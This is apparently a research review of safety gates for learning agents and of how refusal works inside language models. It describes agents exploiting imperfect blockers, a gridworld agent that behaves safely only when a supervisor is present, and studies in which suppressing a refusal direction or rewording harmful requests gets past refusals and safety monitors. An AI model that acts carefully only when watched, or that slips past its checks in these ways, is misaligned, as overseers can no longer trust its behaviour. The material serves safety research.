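In the USB task, the trained robot also succeeded in more attempts, 83% compared with 68% for the risk-only baseline. These averages come from only three training runs per method, each lasting three hours, but the difference is large. Over all three tasks, a gate that used only uncertainty did poorly, allowing about 11% more unsafe events than one that used only risk.

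### How many unfamiliar dangers SEVI catches

The detection rates need careful reading because "positive" means unsafe in SEVI but safe in UNISafe.

| Term | In SEVI | In UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | Hazard caught | Safe state recognised |
| False positive | False alarm | Miss |
| True negative | Safe run passed | Unsafe state caught |
| False negative | Miss | False alarm |

A high false positive rate is therefore a nuisance in SEVI but a danger in UNISafe. The UNISafe paper seems to confuse the two kinds of error in one passage, where it describes a filter that misses many unsafe states as one that often rejects safe states.

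Shithil and Liu tested the critics on complete runs under familiar and shifted conditions. For the shifted conditions, they changed how the simulated tasks looked and were set up, and placed distracting objects and rearranged cables around the USB port.

| Task and conditions | Unsafe runs caught, risk-only baseline | Unsafe runs caught, SEVI | Safe runs passed, risk-only baseline | Safe runs passed, SEVI |
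|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, familiar | 77% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Blocks, shifted | 61% | 73% | 71% | 88% |
| Nut, familiar | 23% | 66% | 81% | 83% |
| Nut, shifted | 38% | 48% | 59% | 83% |
| USB, familiar | 58% | 82% | 81% | 86% |
| USB, shifted | 51% | 57% | 65% | 91% |

Under shifted conditions, SEVI missed 43% of the unsafe USB runs and 52% of the unsafe nut runs. Its balanced accuracy in the shifted USB test was 16 percentage points above the baseline's, but 13 of those points came from fewer false alarms and only 3 from catching more unsafe runs. For the nut, the split was 12 and 5. Reducing false alarms makes the robot more useful but doesn't prevent accidents. A critic that estimated uncertainty by dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off, caught 55% of the unsafe nut runs, compared with SEVI's 48%, but it also raised false alarms in 46%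 of the safe ones.

An uncertainty trigger should switch on more often when conditions change, but in the USB task SEVI's gate switched on less often. When conditions shifted from familiar to new, the share of unsafe runs with an alarm fell from 82% to 57%, and the share of safe runs with one fell from 14% to 9%. The gate evidently didn't identify many of the new situations as new.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the uncertainty trigger. In the shifted USB test, SEVI passed 91% of the safe runs with the trigger and only 64% without it. Adding a second trigger to an otherwise unchanged gate cannot reduce the number of alarms, so the two versions presumably also differed in their critic or risk threshold.

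### Novel is not the same as dangerous

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested whether detecting novelty makes an agent safer. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 attempts. They then changed one thing at a time by doubling each of the box's dimensions, making it 20 times as heavy, placing it close to the edge of the table, setting it moving sideways, or replacing it with a sphere. They counted a fall from more than 10 centimetres as a violation.

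The researchers compared three novelty detectors. One measured how far each state was from the recorded ones, and the other two predicted the next state or states and measured the error. By the usual standard, all three worked well. A randomly chosen step from a disturbed run had about a 90% chance of getting a higher novelty score than one from a normal run.

Haider and colleagues then checked whether the alarms came in time. For each violation, they replayed the run and froze the arm earlier and earlier until the box no longer fell. An alarm counted as a success only if it came before the last moment when freezing the arm would have kept the box from falling. The detection figures in the table are for the detector with the best average catch rate.

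| Change | Violations in 100 runs | Preventable by freezing | Caught in time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Heavy box | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

Averaged over the five changes, the three detectors caught 52% to 65% of the dangers in time and had false alarm rates of 81% to 85%. With the large box, the best detector raised an alarm almost every time, whether or not there was danger. The heavy box was hard because the detectors received only positions and movements, which gave no sign of its weight before the robot touched it. On average, the arm had to freeze about 19 steps before the fall.

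Better novelty detection alone wouldn't remove the false alarms. Of the 500 disturbed runs, 302 had no violation, so a detector that recognised every change would still have raised a needless alarm in those 302. UNISafe reports the same problem with a simulated car. The car was safe once it left the mapped area, but the world model had no data from there. The researchers used the car's true position from the simulator to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the map. A real robot would need some other evidence that the unfamiliar area was safe.

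### When the detector is confidently wrong

Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and then an ensemble gives no warning. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) trained five copies of a robot's policy on demonstrations and used the disagreement between the copies' actions to predict failures. The predictions scored 0.525, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the policy failed, the copies tended to choose the same wrong action.

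This ensemble predicted actions, whereas UNISafe's predicts their results, so the finding doesn't carry over directly. But the UNISafe paper acknowledges a similar weakness, that a situation can count as familiar and still get a wrong prediction. UNISafe's ensemble is also separate from the world model, so it may not show where the world model is unreliable.

Ahmed and Begum collected more failures instead of relying on uncertainty. They built a virtual copy of the robot's workspace from 100 photographs, which took about 20 minutes. They then ran the policy there about 500 times per task, with objects moved by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 30 degrees. About 40% of these runs failed.

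Their gate combines three scores for how visible, recognisable and graspable the object is. The recognisability score falls as the camera image becomes less like those in the demonstrations. A network adjusts the weight of each score during the task, because the gripper unavoidably hides the object while grasping it. With equal weights, the gate raised a false alarm in every safe run. A second network predicts the lowest combined score still to come. If this prediction is negative, the controller changes the proposed action in small steps until it is positive, and stops the robot if ten steps aren't enough.

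On the real robot, this raised the success rate from 25% to 100% when picking up a sweet and from 20% to 100% when moving an object to a bowl, with 50 runs per condition. (The 25% probably comes from a different number of runs, since a quarter of 50 isn't a whole number.) When objects were further out of place than in the virtual runs, the gate's predictions became unreliable. Ahmed and Begum trained the detector on a known range of dangers. This works well within that range but does not solve the problem of truly new dangers.

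### Caution that shrinks as data grow

Some learned safety critics deal with missing data by overestimating risk everywhere. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe But Not Sorry* that this blurs the difference between dangerous and merely unfamiliar actions. If almost every action looks risky, the agent also can't learn which changes would make it safer.

Their critic adds caution mainly where it is uncertain, and doubles the added weight where the predicted cost is above average. They measure uncertainty by calculating how strongly each training example affects the critic's parameters. The agents had about 40% fewer violations than with earlier methods and earned similar or higher rewards. But the doubling mostly applies to dangers the critic already partly recognises. An unfamiliar hazard with a low predicted cost gets only half the extra weight of an equally unfamiliar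 one with a high predicted cost.

Bethell and colleagues also create artificial examples between uncertain data points and nearby ones where the critic is confident. This assumes that the cost changes fairly smoothly between the two. An unrecorded danger like the purple rectangle could lie between two safe points, and the artificial examples would then mark it as safe.

UNISafe's caution also stays the same during use, because its training data are fixed. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, let the gate relax as the agent learns. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, starts with some recorded data and a definition of failure, and repeats three steps:

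1. Train a model of the environment that also estimates its own uncertainty.
2. Train a gate inside this model to avoid both failures and uncertain situations, until it passes a test in the model.
3. Let the agent explore with the gate on, and add the new data to the recordings.

Each round usually enlarges the region where the model is certain, so the next gate can allow more. In one simulated task, a cart balancing a pole had to travel to a position far outside the initial data, and it got there with at most one failure during training. In this task and one with a two-legged walker, the agents had at least 100 times fewer failures than with the other methods tested.

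The walker performed about as well with Dyna-SAuR as with another safe learning method, but it stopped improving, and its region of certainty grew less than the cart's. Eisele and colleagues consider this a limitation in environments with many variables (the walker has 17, the cart four). An agent that ignored safety earned more reward in both tasks. Dyna-SAuR also depends on its uncertainty estimate at the edge of the known region. If the model's predictions there are wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low, the gate allows exploration it should block.

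### Recovery in an unfamiliar situation

Even when a gate detects that a situation is new, the recovery policy may handle it no better than the task policy. Freezing the arm prevented only 27 of the 68 falls in the moving-box runs, because the box kept moving after the arm stopped, and an earlier alarm wouldn't have prevented the other 41.

SEVI's recovery policy learns to lower the estimated risk and ignores uncertainty. If the risk estimate is unreliable and the gate switches on for that reason, the gate hands control to a policy trained on that same estimate. The recovery policy also learns to stay close to human demonstrations, which should limit the damage, but those demonstrations cover only known kinds of failure. Shithil and Liu used 150 demonstrations for each simulated task and 200 for the USB task.

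UNISafe's recovery policy avoids uncertain steps, but sometimes every available step is uncertain. The researchers therefore suggest that the robot stop and ask for human help if the recovery policy's own action exceeds the uncertainty threshold. In a Jenga demonstration, the system's uncertainty stayed low after they changed the colour of the target block, so it kept working. It stopped when the scene looked very different. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm beside a Jenga tower, but a car that stops on a motorway could cause an accident.

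Another option is a recovery policy that doesn't depend on training data. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) proposes this for a particle accelerator where a learned controller sets the strength of 22 magnets. An encoder compresses measurements of the beam into three numbers. If these are too far from their typical values, the system switches to extremum seeking, a method that makes small changes to the magnets and uses the measured effect on the beam to choose the next ones. Extremum seeking needs no model of the accelerator, so it can still work after conditions change.

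In Saxena and Scheinker's simulation, the novelty score rose as one magnet moved by up to a metre along the beamline, a change absent from the controller's training. They haven't yet shown that the complete system keeps the beam safe after switching. They warn that extremum seeking can be slow with 22 magnets and may settle on poor settings. If the gate switches late, the beam may already be hitting the pipe wall during the search.

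## Does an agent trained with a gate learn to be careful by itself?

An agent trained with a gate often doesn't learn to be careful by itself. In several experiments, such agents broke safety rules once researchers switched the gate off. In one experiment, they did so in two thirds of all steps. Penalising the agent for triggering the gate usually helped. But training without an outside gate can favour an agent that is careful only when it sees a familiar warning sign.

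### Why training can favour conditional caution

In an invented example, a delivery robot earns 1 point per trip, minus 0.1 points if it drives carefully, because that takes longer. During training, danger arises only on the 5% of trips when a warning light flashes. A robot that always drives carefully earns 0.9 points per trip. A robot that drives carefully only when the light flashes averages 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995 points. Neither has an accident, so even a very large penalty for accidents wouldn't change the comparison. Training therefore favours the second robot, which will still drive at full speed when danger arises without the light.

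Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a similar incentive into a small game in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent walks to a goal and is punished for stepping on a yellow tile only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. The agent earns the most reward by avoiding the tile when supervised and crossing it otherwise, which amounts to an observation gate. The two learning agents they tested on this and similar games were good at earning the visible reward but scored poorly on a hidden measure of the intended behaviour.

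The argument is weaker when careful driving lowers the score only slightly. If it lowers the score by 0.001 points, the second robot's advantage is less than 0.001 points per trip, which may be too small for training to pick up. The argument is also weaker when the warning signs vary. If some dangers come with a siren instead of a light, a robot that reacts only to the light will have accidents, so it has to learn either a list of signs or something about the danger itself.

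The most direct remedy is to include dangers that have no warning sign. Suppose each one causes an accident that loses the robot 10 points unless it is already driving carefully. Always driving carefully then earns more points if such dangers occur on more than 0.95% of trips, or about one in 105. If an accident loses the robot 100 points, the threshold falls to one trip in 1,050.

The argument also covers only which behaviour earns more reward. A neural network may be careful in more situations than its reward requires, for instance because a new danger resembles the old ones. The same question of whether careful behaviour extends to new cases arises when developers fine-tune a language model on requests that are easy to recognise as harmful.

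### What an intervention hides

An outside gate removes even this limited incentive. If a gate takes over whenever the light flashes, a robot that has learned no caution also earns 0.995 points.

Reinforcement learning typically makes an action more likely if it led to more reward. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), this fails when a filter replaces an action, because the executed action no longer depends on the policy. The training algorithm therefore can't use the outcome to work out how to change the policy. The paper's method blends in safe behaviour gradually as the safety margin shrinks, so the policy still affects the executed action and can learn from the outcome.

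Designers can also change the training record. Recovery RL's relabelling makes an unsafe proposal look harmless, because the record pairs it with the result of the recovery policy's action. Designers can add a penalty to that record so that the robot learns the proposal was bad, or they can replace the proposal with the action that the gate substituted.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, derived a safety guarantee that still applies after the gate is gone. Their gate switches on when a proposed action is riskier than the recovery policy's action by more than a threshold η. The recovery policy then takes over, but in the training record the episode ends there with a penalty *K*. To earn close to the maximum, the agent has to avoid triggering the gate. Without the gate, its discounted probability of a violation is at most:

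> *q* + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε/*K*

Here *q* is the estimated risk of using the recovery policy from the start, and σ is how much the gate may underestimate risk in a single step. γ is the discount factor, and ε is how far the agent's total reward falls short of the best possible in the modified task.

If *q* is 1%, γ is 0.99, σ and η are both 0.0001, and ε/*K* is 0.5%, the limit is 3.5%. Raising σ to 0.001 raises the limit to 12.5%, so small errors in the gate can leave the agent much less safe even after the gate is removed. A larger penalty reduces the last term, but the agent may lose more reward if the best policy would sometimes have triggered the gate. In simulated robot tasks, Wagener and colleagues' agents had a small fraction of the unsafe training runs of standard methods, and their final policies were safe without the gate.

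### Switching the gate off

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, disabled every intervention at test time. Their agent had to move a point across a plane to a goal, with a circular danger zone in the middle. It learned from its own attempts, without a reward function. It treated each path as a good example of how to reach the place where the path ended. If the path missed its intended goal, the agent also treated it as a bad example for that goal.

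During training, the researchers either replaced an unsafe action with the best safe alternative, blocked it so that the point stayed in place, or labelled it as certain to fail. They also combined the label with each intervention. In 5,000 test runs per version, almost all versions of the agent reached their goals accurately and kept out of the zone's inner core. Replacing actions probably worked because the agent imitates the paths it actually takes, including detours. The danger zone never moved, which also made the task easier.

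Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), which gives the most detailed figures. In one task, a simulated spacecraft had to dock with another while obeying a speed limit that fell from about 0.5 metres per second at 150 metres away to 0.24 at 20 metres. The gate was a switching controller. Each row of the table shows averages for ten agents, each tested 100 times with the gate on and 100 times with it off.

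| Training | Steps over the limit, gate off | Docked, gate off | Docked, gate on | Interventions per run, gate on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, no penalty | 132 of 261 | 47% | 60% | 269 |
| No gate, penalty for violations | 1.1 of 759 | 68% | 67% | 1.0 |
| Gate, no penalty | 155 of 230 | 83% | 85% | 242 |
| Gate, penalty for interventions | 1.2 of 703 | 89% | 88% | 1.1 |
| Gate, corrected actions in the record | 18 of 18 | 0% | 0% | 371 |

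Training with the gate alone made the agents better at docking but no more careful. With the gate off, they broke the speed limit in 67% of steps, compared with 51% for agents trained with neither gate nor penalty. Penalizing either violations or interventions reduced this to about 0.2%. Replacing the agents' proposed actions with the gate's actions failed completely. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the gate's interventions near the limit kept these agents from exploring alternatives.

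Penalising interventions didn't always stop agents from becoming dependent on the gate. When the gate simulated the recovery policy before each action instead of using a formula, penalised agents docked in 73% of runs with the gate on but only 46% with it off. There was no such drop with the same kind of gate and penalty in a three-dimensional version of the task. Even within one set-up, whether an agent became dependent on the gate varied with the random numbers used in training.

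The gate mattered little when the task rewarded safe behaviour. In a pendulum-balancing test, most agents trained with a gate but no penalty were just as safe after it was removed, because letting the pendulum fall also ended the reward. Agents trained on corrected actions were again the exception, lasting only 65 of 200 steps on average.

Dependence was more common with an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from the agent's latest behaviour, than with an off-policy one, which can also learn from other behaviour. Leike and colleagues recount a theoretical result that may partly explain this. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning are unaffected by who chose the executed action, while on-policy methods learn values that include the effects of the interventions.

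In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), penalties for blocked moves taught an agent only part of the caution that a shield had kept it from learning. The agent played a two-player version of Snake, with a reward that encouraged it to take risks to cut off its opponent. The shield blocked moves with a collision risk above a threshold, and in two versions the agent also lost 100 points for each blocked move. After training, each agent played 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without one.

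| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, penalty | 741 | 925 |

When the shield was removed, the agent that had trained with it won 208 fewer times, compared with 43 fewer for the agent that had trained without one. The paper suggests that the penalties were less effective because they came when a collision was merely possible, several moves before one would have happened. Actual collisions taught the agent without a shield more clearly, but it had to crash many times to learn, which is acceptable only in a simulation.

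*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes phasing the shield out instead of removing it suddenly. The designer applies the shield with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent gradually experiences the results of its unsafe actions. This still requires some violations, and the paper recommends it for cases where violations are unfortunate but not critical.

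A gate can also make an agent worse at avoiding dangers the gate doesn't cover. In *ShieldNN* (2020), training a simulated vehicle with a filter that kept it away from obstacles made it hit the curb more often, both during training and in later tests.

### Forgetting rare disasters

An agent that has learned to avoid a disaster may later forget how. Lipton and colleagues described this in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse* (2016). As the agent improves, disasters become rare in its data. Training then fits the network to its other experiences, until the agent drifts back into the dangerous states. Suppose an agent learns from its latest 100,000 steps. If it has a disaster every 10,000 steps, those steps include about ten. Once it has improved to one disaster per million steps, they usually include none.

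*Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (Grbic and Risi, 2021) describes a method in which a separate network predicts the probability of a catastrophe, and this prediction becomes part of the agent's learning objective. The agent therefore keeps receiving a penalty near dangerous states even when it has had no recent disasters.

An experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits this account. An unshielded agent in a grid world with lava learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Forgetting could be the reason, but the penalty may also have been too small to outweigh the benefit of a risky route.

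A gate can also get worse at recognising danger if it keeps learning from an agent that rarely gets into danger. *FAITH* (2026) therefore keeps old examples of violations and near misses in the training data for its safety critic and filter. This helps the gate keep recognising danger, but little in the task policy's training teaches it to do the same, because the policy learns only from its latest runs and its reward has no safety term.

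### Learning to get past the gate

In *Trial without Error* (2018), Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent disasters throughout training, starting from the first step. A person watched an agent play Atari games for about four hours and blocked catastrophic actions. A network called the blocker learned to imitate these decisions and then took over. In Pong and Space Invaders, where the disasters were simple to recognise, the blocker prevented all of them. An agent that was penalised for disasters but not blocked kept causing them, because it forgot what it had learned. In Road Runner, where the disasters were more complex, the blocker prevented only some of them, and the agent found situations that the blocker misjudged.

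Optimisation makes such discoveries likely. In another invented example, a robot can choose among 100 hazardous shortcuts, and its gate blocks 98 of them. At first, the robot proposes shortcuts at random and the gate misses 2% of them. If the two unblocked shortcuts earn more than the safe route, training makes the robot propose them more often. Eventually it may propose only those two, and the gate then misses every hazardous shortcut proposed. This can happen even if the robot has no information about the gate, because training reinforces whatever earned a reward.

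A penalty for triggering the gate doesn't help here, since it applies only to the 98 blocked shortcuts. Penalizing the violation itself helps if the penalty is large enough. If an unblocked shortcut earns an extra 0.2 points and leads to an accident 1% of the time, the penalty has to be more than 20 points to outweigh the gain. The robot also has to have enough accidents during training to learn from the penalty. Conformal calibration offers little protection, because its limit on misses applies to the kinds of hazard that an earlier policy proposed.

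A gate can also fail because it was built for a different policy. In *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026), a task policy kept 57.8% of its runs safe in an object-transport task. Adding a filter that didn't adapt to that policy reduced this to 18.2%, while a filter that adapted during use raised it to 80.2%. The policy hadn't learned to exploit the filter, so the result shows only how much a mismatch can matter, but it suggests that designers should keep updating a gate while the agent is learning.

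False alarms also affect the policy the agent learns. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) warns that an inaccurate shield can rule out safe actions, including the best ones. An agent that can never try an action cannot discover that the shield was wrong to block it.

Grbic and Risi tried to limit both problems in a later method similar to the blocker. They trained an override network on one simulated task where accidents were acceptable, and rewarded it for leaving the task policy in control unless there was a risk of collision. They then used it to protect new agents learning other tasks. On one of these tasks, the agents had a median of 608 collisions over about 64,500 training episodes, far fewer than agents without the network, and learned the task almost as well.

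### Putting the constraint into the policy's own objective

Instead of using a gate, designers can train a single policy on both reward and safety. A Lagrangian method, for example, maximises the following quantity:

> expected reward − λ × (expected safety cost − budget)

The algorithm raises the weight λ while the cost exceeds the budget and lowers it when the cost is below the budget. The finished policy needs no gate, which is useful when the deployed robot lacks the computing power to run one. In the spacecraft and pendulum experiments, penalising violations without a gate was the most reliable way to train agents that were safe on their own.

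The drawback is that the agent has to commit violations to learn from them. Wagener and colleagues add that many of these methods are numerically unstable and don't guarantee safety during training. A limit on average cost can also permit rare catastrophes.

If the gate stays on, the policy never has to become careful by itself. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a suitable filter, even with no information about the filter, can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraint.

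Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Turning Safety into Competence* with simulated four-legged robots. Two robots competed to reach each other's end of a small field, and a robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. One method used the same learned filter in training and in the matches. The others trained robots without the filter, and the researchers then tested those robots both with and without it.

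| Training method | Safe / won, no filter in matches | Safe / won, filter in matches |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter | Not tested | 90.0% / 76.5% |
| Ending the episode at a violation | 84.2% / 56.0% | 87.6% / 51.3% |
| Fixed penalty | 75.9% / 52.8% | 89.2% / 53.5% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 65.3% / 37.6% | 84.3% / 40.5% |
| Lagrangian | 69.1% / 37.2% | 91.5% / 44.6% |

In the first game, adding the filter after training made every policy safer but hardly helped it win. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter to the policy trained by ending episodes reduced its wins from 68.1% to 46.0% and didn't make it any safer. Training with the filter worked best in both games, but the resulting policies still broke a safety rule in 10% to 12%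 of matches, so the learned filter was far from perfect.

A gate can also protect an agent when conditions change. Bastani tested a policy that had learned to balance a pole on a cart. It was safe in every run under the original conditions, but when the runs lasted longer, its probability of staying safe fell to almost zero. With a shield, the same policy stayed safe in every longer run. The policy had apparently learned to stay safe only for the length of the training runs.

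Some methods combine the two approaches. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates between training steps that improve performance and blocks of steps that correct unsafe behaviour, which avoids weighing reward against safety in a single number. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), by contrast, a reward designed to encourage stable behaviour couldn't replace the gate, and agents trained without the gate spent more time in poorly rewarded states.

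In the delivery-robot example, a constraint in the objective doesn't remove the incentive, because a robot that is careful only when the light flashes also satisfies the constraint.

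## Do language models follow safety rules only where they recognise a risk?

Language models largely follow safety rules only where they recognise a risk. Refusal seems to depend on an internal signal of harmfulness, and models answer many harmful requests for which this signal is weak. But they also help with some requests that they can correctly label as harmful, either because something outweighs the risk or because training never connected that kind of harm to a refusal. They also refuse many requests that pose no obvious danger.

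### How refusal training can create a gate

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it, partly by rewarding it for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. Answering is the model's task policy, and refusing is its recovery policy. A model that refused everything would lose most of the reward, so it has to learn which requests are harmful. If every harmful request in training has an obvious sign of harm, then, as with the delivery robot and its warning light, the model gains nothing by being careful when the sign is missing.

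Researchers can look for such a gate inside the model. While a model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. Some concepts correspond to a direction, a pattern of increases and decreases in these numbers. To find a direction for harmfulness, researchers can average the activations for many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. The further a new request's activations lie along this direction, the more strongly the model represents the request as harmful. That distance works much like a gate's risk score, although no designer chose the score or its threshold.

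*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction in a chat model's internal activations largely controls whether it refuses. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but far fewer when the researchers suppressed the signal along this direction. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests too. The requests stayed the same, so the change in the signal must have caused the change in behaviour.

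A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request was unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. It found a different direction for each kind, but strengthening any of them had much the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that earlier work on these directions found they differ mainly in how the model words its refusal.

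### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

The signal for refusing is also different from the signal for harm. In 2025, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compared activations at the end of the user's request with activations at the end of the full prompt, just before the model answers. Harmful requests had similar activations at the end of the request whether or not the model went on to refuse them, while activations at the end of the prompt mostly reflected whether it would refuse.

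They then tested cause and effect by adding a question to each request about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Strengthening the harmfulness signal changed that answer to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at "No". A model can therefore refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless. The evidence from other models is mixed. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that strengthening the harm signal reversed 33% of a Qwen model's judgements, but an apparent effect in a Llama model disappeared in a better-controlled test.

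*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also found that harmfulness directions can differ between kinds of harm, while refusal directions are more alike. This suggests that a model has several harm detectors connected to one refusal switch. If the detector for one kind of harm is weak, the model can fail to refuse requests of that kind while still refusing others. The connection between detector and switch can also be weak. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned in the middle layers but separated in the late ones. It found a similar structure in five model families and proposed training that keeps the two directions aligned.

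Reblitz-Richardson traced the origin of the gate in OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes versions from different stages of training. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. By the end of the first training stage, the model's representation of moral content had a similarity of 0.999 with that of the fully trained base model. Fine-tuning rotated it once, reducing the similarity to 0.757, and then left it almost unchanged. The refusal direction, however, had a similarity of only 0.155 with its closest precursor. Fine-tuning apparently added a new gate to a model that already represented moral content well.

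In OLMo, this gate used little of that moral content. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests that called for opposite moral judgements and copied parts of the model's internal state from one to the other. Copying only the moral content produced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgement but 24% of the full effect on refusal, which responded mainly to a narrower signal of harm. The test used only 42 pairs, so the size of the gap between these figures is uncertain. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 79% and 85%, so its refusals seem to draw on moral content much more broadly.

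### How much compliance varies between kinds of harm

If a model has separate detectors for separate harms, its caution should vary from one harm to another. Bugaud (2026) tested this in *Unpredictable Safety* with five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, using 20 scenarios in each of seven areas. Each scenario had two versions, a request to analyse a harm and a request for help in causing it. Every model answered each version three times, and one of the five, Gemma 3, scored all the answers, including its own. An answer counted as assistance if it scored at least 3 out of 5 for harmful guidance.

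| Area | Responses that assisted | Cases where the model identified the harm in one version and assisted in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 4% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 14% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 14% |
| Labour exploitation | 49.7% | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 53% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79% |

The area of a request explained 36% of the variation in scores, compared with 15% for the choice of model. But requests in the same area could get very different responses. Within labour exploitation, the models never assisted with exploiting migrants, but they assisted in 84.4% of responses about monitoring workers. Under a stricter definition that counted only scores of 4 or 5 as assistance, the rate still ranged from 0.7% for environmental crime to 56.7% for surveillance.

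No human checked the scores, although Llama 3.3, another of the tested models, agreed with Gemma 3 on 95% of a sample. Bugaud chose the areas partly because they differ in legal status, so a random selection might show a smaller spread. The wording of the requests also varied between areas, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the harm from the effect of the wording.

Newer commercial models were much safer. Bugaud tested five of them through GitHub's Copilot, which may add its own filters. Average assistance rates ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1. Scientific fraud and surveillance again had the highest rates, averaging 16.4% and 9.4%. In the four areas with dedicated criminal laws, four of the five models never assisted.

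Other tests also found that models were more cautious about some risks than others. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models declined about 95% of requests concerning violent crime but only 47% of those for specialised advice. Some of that difference may be appropriate, since a question about medicine or law often deserves an answer. Variants of Claude Opus 4.6 declined everything in several severe categories but only 50% of requests concerning indiscriminate weapons. However, each model received about 200 prompts spread over 14 categories, so the figure for a single category can rest on very few prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants on spoken requests and found that most gave unsafe responses more often about privacy and psychological harm than about physical and financial harm. Muse Spark 1.2 had a low overall rate of unsafe responses but was still disproportionately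 weak on psychological harm.

### Why a model might help with a harmful request

A model may comply with a risky request because its risk detector misses the risk, because it recognises the risk but something else outweighs it, or because it never learned to refuse that kind of request. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, but measurements of the model's internal activity can help. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

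| Test | Missed risk | Outweighed risk | Rule never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the harm signal while the model answers | Weak | Strong | Weak or strong |
| Strengthen the harm signal | Model refuses | Model refuses if the change is large enough | Little effect |
| Remove the competing pressure | Little effect | Model refuses | Little effect |

Asking the model whether a request is harmful gives weaker evidence. The question directs the model towards the harm, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model represented the harm while it was helping. Bugaud's last column has this problem because the analysis and the assistance came from separate conversations.

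Even so, that column suggests that the explanation varies by area. Dividing it by the rate of assistance gives about 92% for surveillance and 27% for trafficking. These shares are rough because one column counts responses and the other counts combinations of model and scenario. Models could nearly always identify the harm in the other version when they helped with surveillance, but often didn't identify it clearly there when they helped with trafficking, which is more consistent with missing the risk.

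### When the wording hides the harm

The best evidence that models miss risks comes from requests with the same aim but different wording. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in three versions, from blunt to indirect. Language models and human annotators checked that the aim stayed the same. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight attempts. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version. Automated graders rated at least one answer harmful for 86% of these requests, so the softer wording rarely made the request harmless.

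Karne then measured the harm signal in units of its standard deviation among harmless prompts. The signal averaged between 3.1 and 4.9 units for requests that the model refused and between 1.2 and 1.5 for those it answered. For the 344 requests, it fell by an average of 3.8 units between the blunt version and the less explicit version that the model answered. Separate safety monitors tended to miss the same requests.

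These measurements also give a rough estimate of how many failures happened because the model missed the risk. A threshold of 2.1 units flags 1% of harmless prompts. Among the indirect requests that Gemma answered, 76% fell below this threshold, which is consistent with a missed risk. The other 24% had a strong harm signal, but Gemma answered them anyway. Refusal doesn't seem to depend only on this signal, though, because 34% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused were also below the threshold. Karne didn't test whether strengthening the signal in Gemma would restore the refusals.

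### Reasoning models that invent excuses

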